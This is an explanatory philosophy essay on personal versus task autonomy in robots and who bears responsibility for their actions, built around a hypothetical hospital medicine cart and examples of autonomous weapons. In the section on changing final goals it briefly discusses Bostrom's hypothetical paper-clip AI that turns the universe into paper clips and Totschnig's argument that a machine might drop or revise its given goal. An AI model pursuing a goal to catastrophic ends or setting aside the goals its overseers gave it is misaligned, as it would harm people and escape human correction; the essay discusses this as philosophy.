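# Personal Autonomy and Task Autonomy in Robots, and Who Is Responsible for What They Do

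## What autonomy means for a person and for a robot

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". Philosophers call people autonomous when they govern themselves, acting on their own aims, values or reasons rather than ones forced on them by others. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it does a task without human help. Both uses imply some independence but otherwise have little in common. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may clean a floor without help but have no view on whether the floor should be clean.

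The difference matters most when a machine does harm. Philosophers tie a person's autonomy closely to her responsibility, so calling her autonomous suggests that others may blame her for what she does. An engineer who calls a robot autonomous is making no claim about blame. Somebody who misses this change of sense can blame the robot, or excuse the people who built and deployed it, just because it was called autonomous.

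### From self-governing cities to self-governing people

Autonomy began as a political term. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a Greek city-state was autonomous if it had the authority to make its own laws and manage its own affairs independently of any foreign power. The chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* calls the heroine *autonomos*, and according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Autonomy*, this accuses her of setting her own judgment above the laws of the city. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* identifies only one ancient writer, the orator Dio of Prusa (about 50 to 120 CE), who spoke of autonomous persons in roughly the modern sense.

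Medieval philosophers did little with the idea of autonomy, and early modern writers applied it to states and to churches that claimed independence from the Pope. Philosophers began to apply it to persons in the eighteenth century. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, without using the word, defined moral freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself". Immanuel Kant, whom Rousseau strongly influenced, built his ethics on the idea that a rational will gives itself the moral law, regardless of its appetites.

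Personal autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by aims, values or reasons that are one's own. It is broader than Kant's moral autonomy, which concerns only moral obligation, and can show in any part of life, such as the choice of a job or religion. Most recent work deals with this broader kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as being moved by considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside. Theories differ on what makes an aim one's own, but they commonly require both competence (self-control, an ability to reason) and some sign that the aim is authentic.

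The same entry distinguishes freedom from autonomy, and basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are really hers. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself, which any plausible account must grant to most adults, while perhaps nobody reaches ideal autonomy. A fair test for a robot would use basic autonomy, because most of the robot's users also lack the self-knowledge that the ideal kind requires.

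### What engineers mean by the word

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines autonomy in its vocabulary *Robotics* (2021) as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The definition does not specify who intends the tasks. ISO also includes "a degree of autonomy" in its definition of a robot, so every robot is autonomous to some extent in this sense. A draft of the vocabulary adds that one can evaluate the degree of autonomy for a particular application by the quality of decision-making and by independence.

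Other definitions in the field also don't require a robot to choose its own goal. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* cites one on which a robot is autonomous to the extent that it can sense its surroundings, plan and act towards a goal, "either given or created by the robot". This definition treats the two cases alike, though a philosopher would want to know whether the robot was given its goal or created it. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, explicitly counts a robot as fully autonomous even when a human has assigned the task, provided that the robot performs each action towards it alone. In one study that the review classified this way, people told a robot to fetch food or clean, and it did the task by itself.

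Task autonomy is the capacity to carry out a given task, in a given setting, without human help after activation. It comes in degrees and is always relative to something, such as a task or another agent. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* reports a precise definition by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, in which an agent that depends on another agent to complete a task is not autonomous from that agent for that task, though it may be for other tasks.

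One hypothetical example is a hospital robot, a waist-high cart with six locked drawers that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. A pharmacist loads the drawers, enters a ward for each and presses a button. Nobody steers the cart after that. Its software works out the route and the order of the stops, calls the lifts, slows the cart for people in the corridor and opens a drawer when a nurse on the right ward holds up her badge. The maker programmed it to keep total travel time short, which it estimates from records of earlier trips. A setting can put urgent drawers first, but the pharmacy manager left it off because it made the rounds longer. A porter on each shift can halt the cart from a screen.

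One evening the pharmacist loads an urgent antibiotic along with five routine drawers, assuming the cart goes to urgent wards first. The software puts the patient's ward last. The dose arrives fifty minutes late, and the patient becomes seriously ill.

The cart is autonomous by the engineers' standard in finding its way and choosing the order of its stops, but not in loading, for which it depends entirely on the pharmacist. The interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* describes real delivery robots similarly, as machines that receive instructions from people at intervals and work without human oversight in between.

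### How the meanings came apart

In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, Haselager (2005) suggested that the confusion arose as robotics developed a technical reading of autonomy, tied to performing tasks independently, while philosophers went on analysing the capacity to choose one's own goals. He concluded that the two groups cannot have a straightforward debate about whether artificial or living creatures are autonomous. A roboticist may point out that the cart crosses the hospital at night with nobody near it, and a philosopher may reply that it never chose to deliver medicine, but these claims don't contradict each other.

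Haselager wanted to narrow the gap, so he proposed that both sides ask what makes a goal one's own. A goal can be a person's own even if someone else supplied it, as parents and teachers often do. Haselager suggested that goals belong to a system through its body and its continuing effort to keep that body stable. Many philosophers would look instead to a person's ability to reflect on her desires and endorse them. On either view, a robot's long record of making deliveries without help would not settle whether its goals are its own.

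In *I sistemi robotici ad autonomia crescente tra etica e diritto*, a law journal article on increasingly autonomous robots, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) distinguished personal autonomy from operational autonomy. They reserved personal autonomy for beings that are aware of themselves and the world around them, and that we presume can be free and act on their own intentions. They held that no device realistically foreseeable from the science of the day meets all these conditions, and they set aside the remote future as irrelevant to current moral and legal problems. Robots have operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a given task without human intervention.

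Amoroso and Tamburrini count even a thermostat as having operational autonomy, because it switches a boiler on and off without help, just as a self-driving car has operational autonomy over road navigation. They accept that this makes the class large and mixed, and that nobody has a precise criterion for separating its sophisticated members from its simple ones. On their account, some of these machines raise a new moral problem because their tasks call for perception and judgment that until recently only humans could supply. They do not claim that the sophisticated machines are closer to personal autonomy than the thermostat is. This seems right, because although the car does a far harder job than the thermostat, somebody else decided what each job was for.

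A person can also have personal autonomy without task autonomy. A patient who cannot lift a spoon without a nurse's help has lost task autonomy over eating, but she can still refuse an operation for her own reasons, and her doctors have to take her refusal seriously.

Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) argue that "autonomy" describes a matter of fact in technical practice, while in human life it has a normative meaning, which concerns what ought to be. Confusing the two risks violating Hume's law, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Getting from the factual report "The cart ordered its stops unaided" to the moral claim "The cart should take the blame" requires a further moral premise that somebody has to defend. The warning is sound, but human autonomy also involves matters of fact, such as whether a person can control herself or reflect on her desires.

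Different authors give roughly this contrast different names. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a "stronger" philosophical notion from a "weaker, more technical" one, and the philosopher Köhler likewise speaks of strong and weak autonomy. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* separates self-directedness, an agent's ability to choose its own goals, from self-sufficiency, its ability to do a task without outside help. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, contrasts autonomy as a condition of moral agency with autonomy as a description of what a system can do in operation. These pairs overlap but do not match exactly. For example, an agent might choose its own goals and still fall short of what Battaglia requires of a moral agent.

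"Personal autonomy" and "task autonomy" are one choice among these labels. Their advantage over "strong" and "weak" is that they do not suggest a single scale, on which a robot that works unaided for long enough would eventually arrive at self-government. Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds the usual notion in artificial intelligence "oddly weak" by philosophical standards because it takes the agent's final goal as fixed. Making such an agent better at reaching that goal leaves the goal where it was. (Totschnig himself disputes the common view that an artificial agent could never change its final goal rationally.)

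### What it means to be responsible

"Responsible", like "autonomous", has more than one meaning. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish its meanings with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she brought about the deaths, but few people would blame her. If she instead belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is still causally responsible and also morally responsible, which means that others can rightly blame her and that she should answer for what she did. Lauwaert and Oimann consider her a rightful candidate for punishment, though blame need not lead to it.

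They add role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. The scientist may have had the job of checking the tubes for cracks, and if she neglected it, she can be blamed for that regardless of what the fly did. They treat legal responsibility, or liability, as a separate matter for lawyers. It is a duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault, as when the law makes a manufacturer pay for a defect that no reasonable care would have caught.

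The late antibiotic involves all of these. The cart is causally responsible for the delay, and so are the pharmacist who sent it and the manager who left the urgent setting off. The manager's role includes seeing that medicines reach patients in time. The hospital may be liable to the patient even if an inquiry finds nobody at fault. None of this shows who, if anyone, is morally responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that moral responsibility requires causal involvement, but they read this broadly enough to include a person who orders a killing that someone else carries out. On this reading, the pharmacist who pressed a button and walked away is still causally involved.

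Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains these as the questions of whether the person acted freely and whether she was aware of what she was doing. Some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, according to the entry's notes, but they still have to ask about both. On one standard account, control means that the agent could have done otherwise, which the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* gives as a partial answer.

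The knowledge condition has several parts. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. At first, it seems we can blame him only if he was aware of four things: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might come of it, and that he had an alternative. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse. He may lose that excuse if his ignorance was his own doing, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, and most think it is at most a partial excuse.

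Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Some require a belief that this very kind of event might follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. The difference is important for people who send out machines. The pharmacy manager probably never pictured an antibiotic arriving fifty minutes late on that particular ward, but it was fairly obvious that an urgent drawer would one day wait behind routine ones.

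Delegating a task means no longer controlling each step, which raises a difficulty if responsibility requires control. Lauwaert and Oimann deny that a person must keep control of what she has started to be responsible for it. They give the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She had no control of the wheel at that moment, but most people would hold her responsible. The example counts against requiring control up to the moment of harm, but not against the ordinary control condition, since the driver was in control when she got into the car. Lauwaert and Oimann do require that a responsible person be able to weigh considerations and decide on that basis, which they call autonomy in the positive sense. They call functioning without human intervention autonomy in the negative sense, and it plays no part in their case for holding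 someone responsible.

According to Müller, anything responsible for what it does must have the stronger, personal kind of autonomy, but a system can have some technical autonomy without raising the question of whether it is itself responsible.

### Six questions, in order

The label "autonomous" is not enough to judge who is responsible for what the hospital cart does. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, similarly recommends that reports describing such machines state what the robot can do separately from who sets its goals, who can override it and who remains accountable, because a single autonomy label hides these differences. Judging responsibility requires answering six questions, and their order matters because the answer to one often decides what the next is about.

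1. **What did people delegate, and what did the machine do unaided?** The pharmacist delegated the deliveries, and the cart's software ordered the stops. If the porter had been steering from his screen that evening, the inquiry would turn to the porter.

2. **Were the aims the machine's own?** The cart followed a rule about travelling time that its maker had written. Its unaided work is no evidence that it held any aim as its own.

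3. **Could the machine answer for the act?** Here the issue is whether it could act on moral reasons and be a proper target of blame. A machine that could might share responsibility with the people around it. If it could not, only people remain to consider.

4. **Do the people who delegated the task have an excuse?** This is where control and knowledge come in, including ignorance that was somebody's own fault. The pharmacist believed that urgent drawers went first, and much depends on whether she should have checked.

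5. **How does responsibility divide among them?** The maker wrote the rule, the manager left a setting off, the pharmacist pressed the button and the porter could have halted the cart. Only those without a full excuse have a share of the blame, and the shares need not be equal.

6. **Which decision should have stayed with a person?** Perhaps a pharmacist should always settle which patient's medicine goes first, while the software picks the corridors. That could be true even if the earlier questions turned up nobody to blame.

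## Establishing what a robot does without human help

The first of the six questions is what people delegated to the machine and what it did unaided. A usable answer names the system, the task, the setting, the human act that started the machine and any opportunity people had to intervene afterwards, so that an investigator can check it. "The hospital cart is autonomous" is too vague to check. A usable answer for the cart might be: "After a pharmacist loads the drawers, enters the destination wards and presses the button, this cart, with its present software, drives from the pharmacy to the surgical ward at night without help, and a porter can stop it from a screen."

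Leaving out any of these details can mislead readers. They might suppose that the cart picks its own medicines if they aren't told about the pharmacist's part, and they wouldn't think to ask what the porter saw on his screen if they didn't know he was involved.

A description of the task can also be too broad. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US military, warned that a mission consists of many changing functions, and that people and computers may split each one differently at any moment. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues quote the warning with approval in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. Delivering medicines is a mission, while ordering the stops and unlocking a drawer are functions, and the nurse with the badge takes part only in the unlocking. Bradshaw and colleagues also call "autonomous system" a misnomer, since no machine or person performs well at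 every task in every situation. They point out that even a Navy SEAL depends on his team for much of what he does.

### Why a thermostat qualifies

Even the simplest machine can seem to work autonomously if its task and setting are narrow enough, and Bradshaw and colleagues give the thermostat as an example. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, supply definitions that show why. They describe a task by its possible states, its starting states, its goal states, the way the states change over time and a time limit. A robot's *behavior potential* is the set of all the courses of events that its algorithm can produce within the limit. Its *success potential* is the part of that set in which it reaches a goal state. Dividing the size of one by the size of the other gives what they call fulfillment:

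Fulfillment = |success potential| / |behavior potential|

A robot with a fulfillment of 1 always succeeds without help. In one example, a thermostat has to bring a room down to a chosen temperature within twenty minutes, starting from anywhere between −30 and 30 °C. Its algorithm turns the air conditioner on if the room is too warm and off otherwise. If the air conditioner is powerful enough to cool the room in time, every run succeeds and fulfillment is 1. The thermostat then has complete task autonomy over its small task, but its behavior potential is tiny because it can do so little.

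That result depends on the conditions. The same thermostat would fulfill its task less well under a one-minute limit, and Bradshaw and colleagues note that nobody designs a home thermostat to work outdoors in Antarctica.

Planning does not guarantee independence either. Goodrich and colleagues also simulated a robot that had to cross a 17-by-17 grid with an irregular wall in the way. In one version, the robot moved in its intended direction only 40 percent of the time. The best plan the software could compute kept the robot near its starting corner, because the narrow gaps in the wall made collisions too likely. Its fulfillment was low, although its algorithm was far more elaborate than the thermostat's.

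The two machines differ in what happens between sensing and acting. The thermostat has no memory and switches directly in response to the temperature. A robot that perceives and plans stores information about its surroundings, compares possible actions and can change its plan when it finds a door shut. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) makes a similar distinction. It classifies a landmine as automatic because it only reacts to a trigger, and requires an autonomous system to be able to change its own internal states without another agent's direct intervention. A thermostat without memory would seem to fail this requirement, but software that follows fixed rules can meet it without learning.

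So the thermostat has task autonomy in the plain sense of working without help, but not in Taddeo and Blanchard's stricter sense. The plain sense is enough for the first question, because an investigator wants to know whether a person or a machine took a given step. Whether the machine planned matters more for judging how well people could have predicted the step.

### Three weapons and their modes

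An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) applies the US military's version of this definition to existing weapons.

Iron Dome is Israel's defense against short-range rockets. Operators set the area to protect in advance. The system detects a launch, tracks the rocket, works out whether it threatens that area and, if so, fires an interceptor. In principle an operator can override the decision to fire, but he has only a split second to do so. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that operators will usually be unwilling to challenge the system's assessment and often unable to, which makes it autonomous in practice. A complete claim about Iron Dome should therefore state how long an operator has to override it, because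 saying only that he can suggests far more control than he has. By contrast, the hospital porter had most of an hour to halt the cart, but his screen may not have shown that one drawer was urgent.

Brimstone is a British missile that aircraft fire at ground targets. In fire-and-forget mode, operators load data defining a search area, and the missile finds and attacks an armored vehicle there without further human intervention. In laser-guided mode, a person selects the vehicle to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini count Brimstone as autonomous only in fire-and-forget mode. Operators choose the mode for each attack, considering factors such as whether civilians are nearby.

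In fire-and-forget mode, people choose the area and the type of vehicle, and the missile finds the individual vehicle. One could argue that people have therefore already selected the target. The US definition doesn't settle this. Taddeo and Blanchard report researcher Heather Roff's complaint that the word "select" leaves it unclear whether detecting a target is included. The dispute matters much less if a claim about the missile's autonomy states who did each step.

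Super aEgis II, a fixed robotic gun made by the South Korean company DoDAAM, guards the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. It identifies and tracks intruders without human help in both of its modes. In unsupervised mode it also fires without anyone's approval, while in supervised mode it fires only when a person gives the command. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the supervised gun as a decision aid joined to a remote-controlled weapon. In that mode it has task autonomy over tracking but not over firing. After a shooting, an investigator would need to know which mode the gun was in at the time and could not learn this from the maker's brochure.

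### Whether autonomous weapons exist

Amoroso and Tamburrini could count some weapons already in service as autonomous because they used the American definition. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody activates it, it can select targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2011 definition was much stricter. It required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and to act on that understanding to bring about the desired state. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that hardly any existing weapon meets this condition. The British delegation to arms talks in Geneva could therefore state in 2016 that autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist".

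The two governments could agree on every technical detail of what Iron Dome does and still give opposite answers about whether it is an autonomous weapon.

The choice of definition affects what a promise or a rule covers. Taddeo and Blanchard cite the campaign group Article 36, which argued that Britain's assurance that it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons could sound progressive without restraining it at all. In the US, anyone in the Defense Department who proposes to develop a weapon that meets the definition must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

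The American approach is better for judging what a machine did unaided. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the US definitions depend mainly on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the weapon is. Investigators can usually find out what the operator did, but they would have much more trouble showing that a missile understood its orders. Amoroso and Tamburrini also prefer the American definition, as a precaution, but they admit that it puts Iron Dome in the same class as a future machine that could tell fighters from civilians in a crowded city. Nobody has found a non-arbitrary dividing line between the two. This drawback seems acceptable here, since an investigator has to describe the particular machine anyway.

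In a 2016 statement that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, the UK said that a fully autonomous weapon would understand what a commander intends and why. This definition does not test for personal autonomy, because even a weapon that met it would be serving the commander's aims.

Both governments have since changed their texts. The US reissued its directive in January 2023, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found that it preserved the 2012 definition. The new wording, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, replaces "human operator" with "operator" and, like the old one, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Iron Dome would thus count as autonomous even if its operator had plenty of time for a veto. (The US Department of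 Defense separately requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is not part of the definition.)

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered another update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on July 24. The deadline was September 3, so anyone applying the 2023 wording should check whether a newer text has replaced it. The Pentagon's plans make the point about overrides more pressing. In a revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. If such a system selected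 and attacked targets, it would meet the 2023 definition even if people watched it closely.

Taddeo and Blanchard found in 2022 that the UK had adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system while keeping its own from 2016 and 2018. NATO's definition requires a system to decide and act towards desired goals within defined parameters, but does not mention understanding a commander's intent. A weapon might therefore count as autonomous under one standard but not the other.

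### What a machine can do and what people let it do

The weapons show that a machine's abilities and people's control over it can vary separately. Bradshaw and colleagues call an entity's capability to take care of itself *self-sufficiency* and its freedom from outside control *self-directedness*. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could have done more by themselves, but a mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team of NASA engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this *under-reliance*. They call the opposite error *over-trust*, in which people let a machine act freely in a situation that exceeds its abilities.

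Self-directedness and self-sufficiency do not match personal and task autonomy neatly. People can give a machine self-directedness or take it away, although the term sounds like self-government. If NASA had sent the engineers home, the rovers would have become more self-directed without acquiring any aims of their own. Conversely, a prisoner has lost much of her freedom from outside control but can still judge her life by her own values. Some researchers hold that generating its own goals makes an agent autonomous. Bradshaw and colleagues classify this view under self-sufficiency, though it sounds closer to personal autonomy.

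Writers also use terms inconsistently. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* used "self-directedness" for the ability to choose one's own goals. A writer who calls a robot highly self-directed may therefore mean that it worked without human help or that it chose its own goals.

The two dimensions of autonomy are also a problem for the popular idea of "levels" of autonomy. The best-known scale, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, has six levels for cars, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). The Defense Science Board recommended that the US military stop debating such levels. Bradshaw and colleagues agree, partly because a machine may be low in self-sufficiency and high in self-directedness at the same time, and a single scale has no obvious place for it. Goodrich and colleagues similarly observe that the levels in an influential older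 scale, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, specify who may start, stop or interrupt the machine, on the assumption that the machine can do the work. A scale is more useful when everyone has already agreed on the task, as with driving, but it still can't replace the details of the case.

### Needing no help and having a choice

A robot may have needed human help even if its log shows no interventions. Suppose a porter walks beside a robotic cart all night without touching it, and people in the corridor step aside because they see him coming. To find out what the cart did unaided, we have to ask whether it would have arrived without him there. The claim that it would have arrived is what philosophers call a counterfactual. On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, the claim is true, roughly, if the cart arrives in the possible situations that lack the porter but are otherwise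 most like the real one.

In *A Conceptual Characterization of Autonomy in the Philosophy of Robotics*, De Florio, Chiffi and Fossa (2022) combine counterfactuals of this kind with branching structures of possible courses of action. They use this combination to define autonomy of performance and autonomy of process, and to distinguish a robotic arm from a rover that explores planets. A natural way to apply these definitions is to say that the arm has autonomy of performance if it would finish its weld with nobody there, even though it can follow only one course. The rover also has autonomy of process, because several courses are open to it and its own workings determine which one it takes.

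On this reading, the hospital cart has both kinds of autonomy. It can reach the ward without help, and its software chooses one order of stops from many. The antibiotic was late because of the order the software chose, since the cart completed every leg without a fault. An investigator who checked only whether the cart arrived unaided would miss this cause.

For *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 research papers. They found that 238 used "autonomous" only as a label, while 235 stated or implied a definition. In 178 of those 235, the word meant that no human operated the robot while it was working. It meant the robot's own involvement in pursuing a goal in only three. They distinguish six forms of autonomy, which the table applies to the cart.

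| Form | What it measures | The hospital cart |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far human operators stay out of the work at runtime | High between loading and unlocking |
| Intentional | How far the robot is involved in pursuing a goal at runtime | High, since it steers towards a stored destination |
| Shared | How far robot and operator are both intentionally involved | Some, because the pharmacist and the cart take turns |
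| Non-deterministic | How far nobody has specified the behavior before runtime | Moderate: its maker fixed the rule but not each route |
| Cognitive | How far the robot takes cognitive action, such as deciding or learning | Some route planning, no moral reasoning |
| Physical | How far the robot takes physical action | It moves freely, but only inside the hospital |

These distinctions can clear up apparent contradictions. Kim and colleagues mention one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot, and another in which it reduced their trust. According to them, the first study seems to have measured how little humans intervened, and the second the robot's cognitive abilities. If so, both findings could be true.

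Kim and colleagues require only that a robot with "intentional autonomy" be directed at a goal and represent that goal internally. They link this form of autonomy to self-determination but explicitly don't require self-awareness. This form's name is the one most likely to mislead, because it suggests that the robot has purposes of its own. A game-playing robot that picks moves to raise its chance of winning scores high even if somebody else decided that it should play, and the cart scores high for the same reason.

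### Two wards, 97 percent and 82 percent

Suppose the hospital records a thousand of the cart's trips to each of two wards. The cart needs help on 30 trips to the surgical ward, usually because somebody has left a bed across the corridor, and on 180 trips to the maternity ward, which has heavy fire doors. It therefore completes 97 percent of the surgical trips and 82 percent of the maternity trips unaided.

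The gap is too large to attribute to chance. If the trips are independent and typical, the 95 percent margin of error is about one percentage point for the surgical ward and two and a half for the maternity ward. The cart and its software are the same on both wards, so the difference comes from the setting. At these rates, the cart has about a 54 percent chance of completing twenty trips in a row without help on the surgical ward, and about a 2 percent chance on the maternity ward.

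Combining the records gives 89.5 percent, which does not match the rate in either ward. The hospital could also raise the combined rate to 95.5 percent without changing the cart, by sending it to the surgical ward on nine trips in ten.

The meaning of the rates also depends on what the hospital counts as a success. If "unaided" means only that nobody had to help, the trip that brought the antibiotic fifty minutes late counts as a success. Goodrich and colleagues' definitions prevent this because they require a goal and a time limit in advance. With a thirty-minute limit for urgent drawers, that trip would be a failure, even though the cart made it without help.

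Neither rate measures whose aims the cart serves. If the hospital raised the maternity ward's rate from 82 to 97 percent by fitting automatic doors, the cart would still follow its maker's rule about travel time.

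## Testing whether a robot has aims of its own

The hospital cart's trip records would look the same whether or not the cart cared about patients, so we need other evidence to answer the second of the six questions, whether the machine's aims were its own. What counts as evidence depends on what makes an aim one's own, which philosophers have debated for decades, mostly with people in mind.

### Approving of one's own desires

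In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin argued that a person's autonomy depends on her attitude to her own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't want one. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish is a second-order desire. On their view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person acts autonomously if she acts on a first-order desire that she endorses with a second-order desire. The smoker who gives in to her craving doesn't act autonomously, even though nobody forced her to smoke.

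To pass, a robot would have to represent its own aims, form an attitude to them and act on that attitude. The cart has a rule about travel time but no attitude to the rule. An engineer could add a program that inspects the rule every morning and approves or deletes it. The cart would then have something like a second-order desire, but the engineer would also have chosen the standard for approval.

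The most serious objection to Frankfurt's theory is that a hypnotist could plant a second-order desire in somebody, who would then wholeheartedly approve of whatever the hypnotist wanted her to do. A robot's maker is in much the same position as the hypnotist. Frankfurt held that the origin of a desire doesn't matter, only whether the person identifies with it, but that is hard to accept in the hypnotist's case. The philosopher John Christman responded by adding a condition about how the person came to have the desire.

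### Acting on reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look instead at the process that leads to an act. They hold that a person needs "guidance control" to be responsible. The process must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that she can recognize reasons for and against an act, including moral ones, and act on them. It must also be her own, meaning she understands how her acts come about and accepts responsibility for them. Battaglia treats guidance control as an account of autonomy and argues that machines cannot have it.

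There is good reason to slow down for people in the corridor, and the cart does so. But it responds only to the few inputs its maker planned for. When the urgent setting is off, the cart doesn't change its route if a patient gets worse. To meet the first part of the condition, a robot would have to take account of reasons that nobody had listed for it in advance.

Battaglia's case against machines relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that making a claim means taking on a commitment that others may challenge. She argues that machines, however advanced, produce outputs without making such commitments. This seems right about the cart but is less convincing about every possible machine. A future system might answer challenges and change course when it lost the argument, and Battaglia would need to show why that was only imitation. Her account also makes it difficult to keep the six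 questions separate. If owning an aim requires accepting responsibility, nobody can decide whether the robot's aims are its own before deciding whether it can be responsible. Responsiveness to reasons is an easier test to use, since an investigator can change the reasons and see whether the robot's behavior changes.

### Giving oneself a law

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply Kant's idea of self-legislation to machines. They count behavior as autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it. Only biology and chemistry explain why a mosquito bites, but a man who holds his breath to stop his hiccups also has a reason for doing so. In their view, reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and they are coherent only if they satisfy ethical principles. Hooker and Kim conclude that no autonomous action is unethical.

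The main example is a person who lies because deceiving people is convenient. If this reason justifies her lie, it justifies the same lie for anyone else with the same reason. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop working, so her reason undermines itself.

To be truly autonomous, a machine would need to form its own plans, give the real reason for each, and check whether that reason would still hold if everyone acted on it. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance with many narrow instructions to use its siren on non-emergency trips, each for a particular route and hour. Each instruction looks harmless because it rarely applies. But the real reason for all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that reason, other drivers would start ignoring sirens. A truly autonomous ambulance would have to work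 this out. The output of its neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) would not be enough, because Hooker and Kim consider that output a cause of the behavior and not a reason for it.

They also describe a nursing-home robot that tells the staff when a patient refuses her medicine, but only if she agreed to this policy when she moved in. The robot behaves ethically without being autonomous, because its designer did the moral reasoning.

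The problem with this theory is that it makes autonomous wrongdoing impossible. A careful fraudster has a plan and knows why he is carrying it out, yet Hooker and Kim would have to say that he isn't really acting. In an earlier version of the paper, Hooker (2018) accepted that agents might not be responsible for their actions in the sense of being able to choose otherwise, and suggested that ethics would do better without the notion of responsibility. But anyone trying to find out who is to blame needs that notion. Most recent theories of personal autonomy allow for autonomous wrongdoing because they don't require a person's aims to be moral.

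### Changing one's final goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig uses a different test, asking whether an agent can choose its own ultimate goal. He disputes the common view that a rational machine would judge every option by its existing final goal, and would keep it because giving it up would nearly always make that goal harder to reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined such a machine, an AI with the goal of making paper clips that ends up turning the whole universe into them.

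Totschnig replies that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world. As the paper-clip machine learned more, it would have to decide whether an object still counted as a paper clip once there was no paper left to clip. It might also consider whether the goal was worth pursuing. Totschnig expects that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need a basis in values, and would drop a goal that had none. A self-driving car can't reconsider its goal this way because it learns only about road traffic. Totschnig claims that a machine with this ability is possible in principle, not that anyone could build one today.

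However, a machine could understand that its goal had no justification and still pursue it, just as a gambler may agree that gambling is pointless and place another bet. It would change the goal only if it already valued having justified goals. Totschnig does think the system's values would govern any change of goal, but this leaves open whether those values are its own. Segerdahl (2022), who works on research ethics at Uppsala University, suspects that people in this discussion are projecting a human self-image onto future AI, though he admits his impression may be wrong.

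Changing a goal isn't enough for autonomy. If a software fault rewrote the cart's rule about travel time, the cart would have a new goal but would be no more autonomous. Nor is a change of goal necessary, since a person can be autonomous and keep the same goal all her life.

### Keeping a body going

Haselager proposes that goals belong to a system through the upkeep of its body. This requires much less intelligence of a robot, and even allows a system to own a goal that it cannot ignore. A 2007 post on the blog *Institutional Robotics* summarizes his paper and gives the example of a robot that regulates its own energy level.

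Driving to its charger when its battery runs low doesn't show that the cart has aims of its own. An engineer chose the battery level at which it does so, and a cart that runs flat works as well as before once somebody plugs it in, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies. Haselager thought that robots could get closer to owning their goals if designers stopped specifying the details of their behavior and let it evolve over many generations, preferably along with their bodies.

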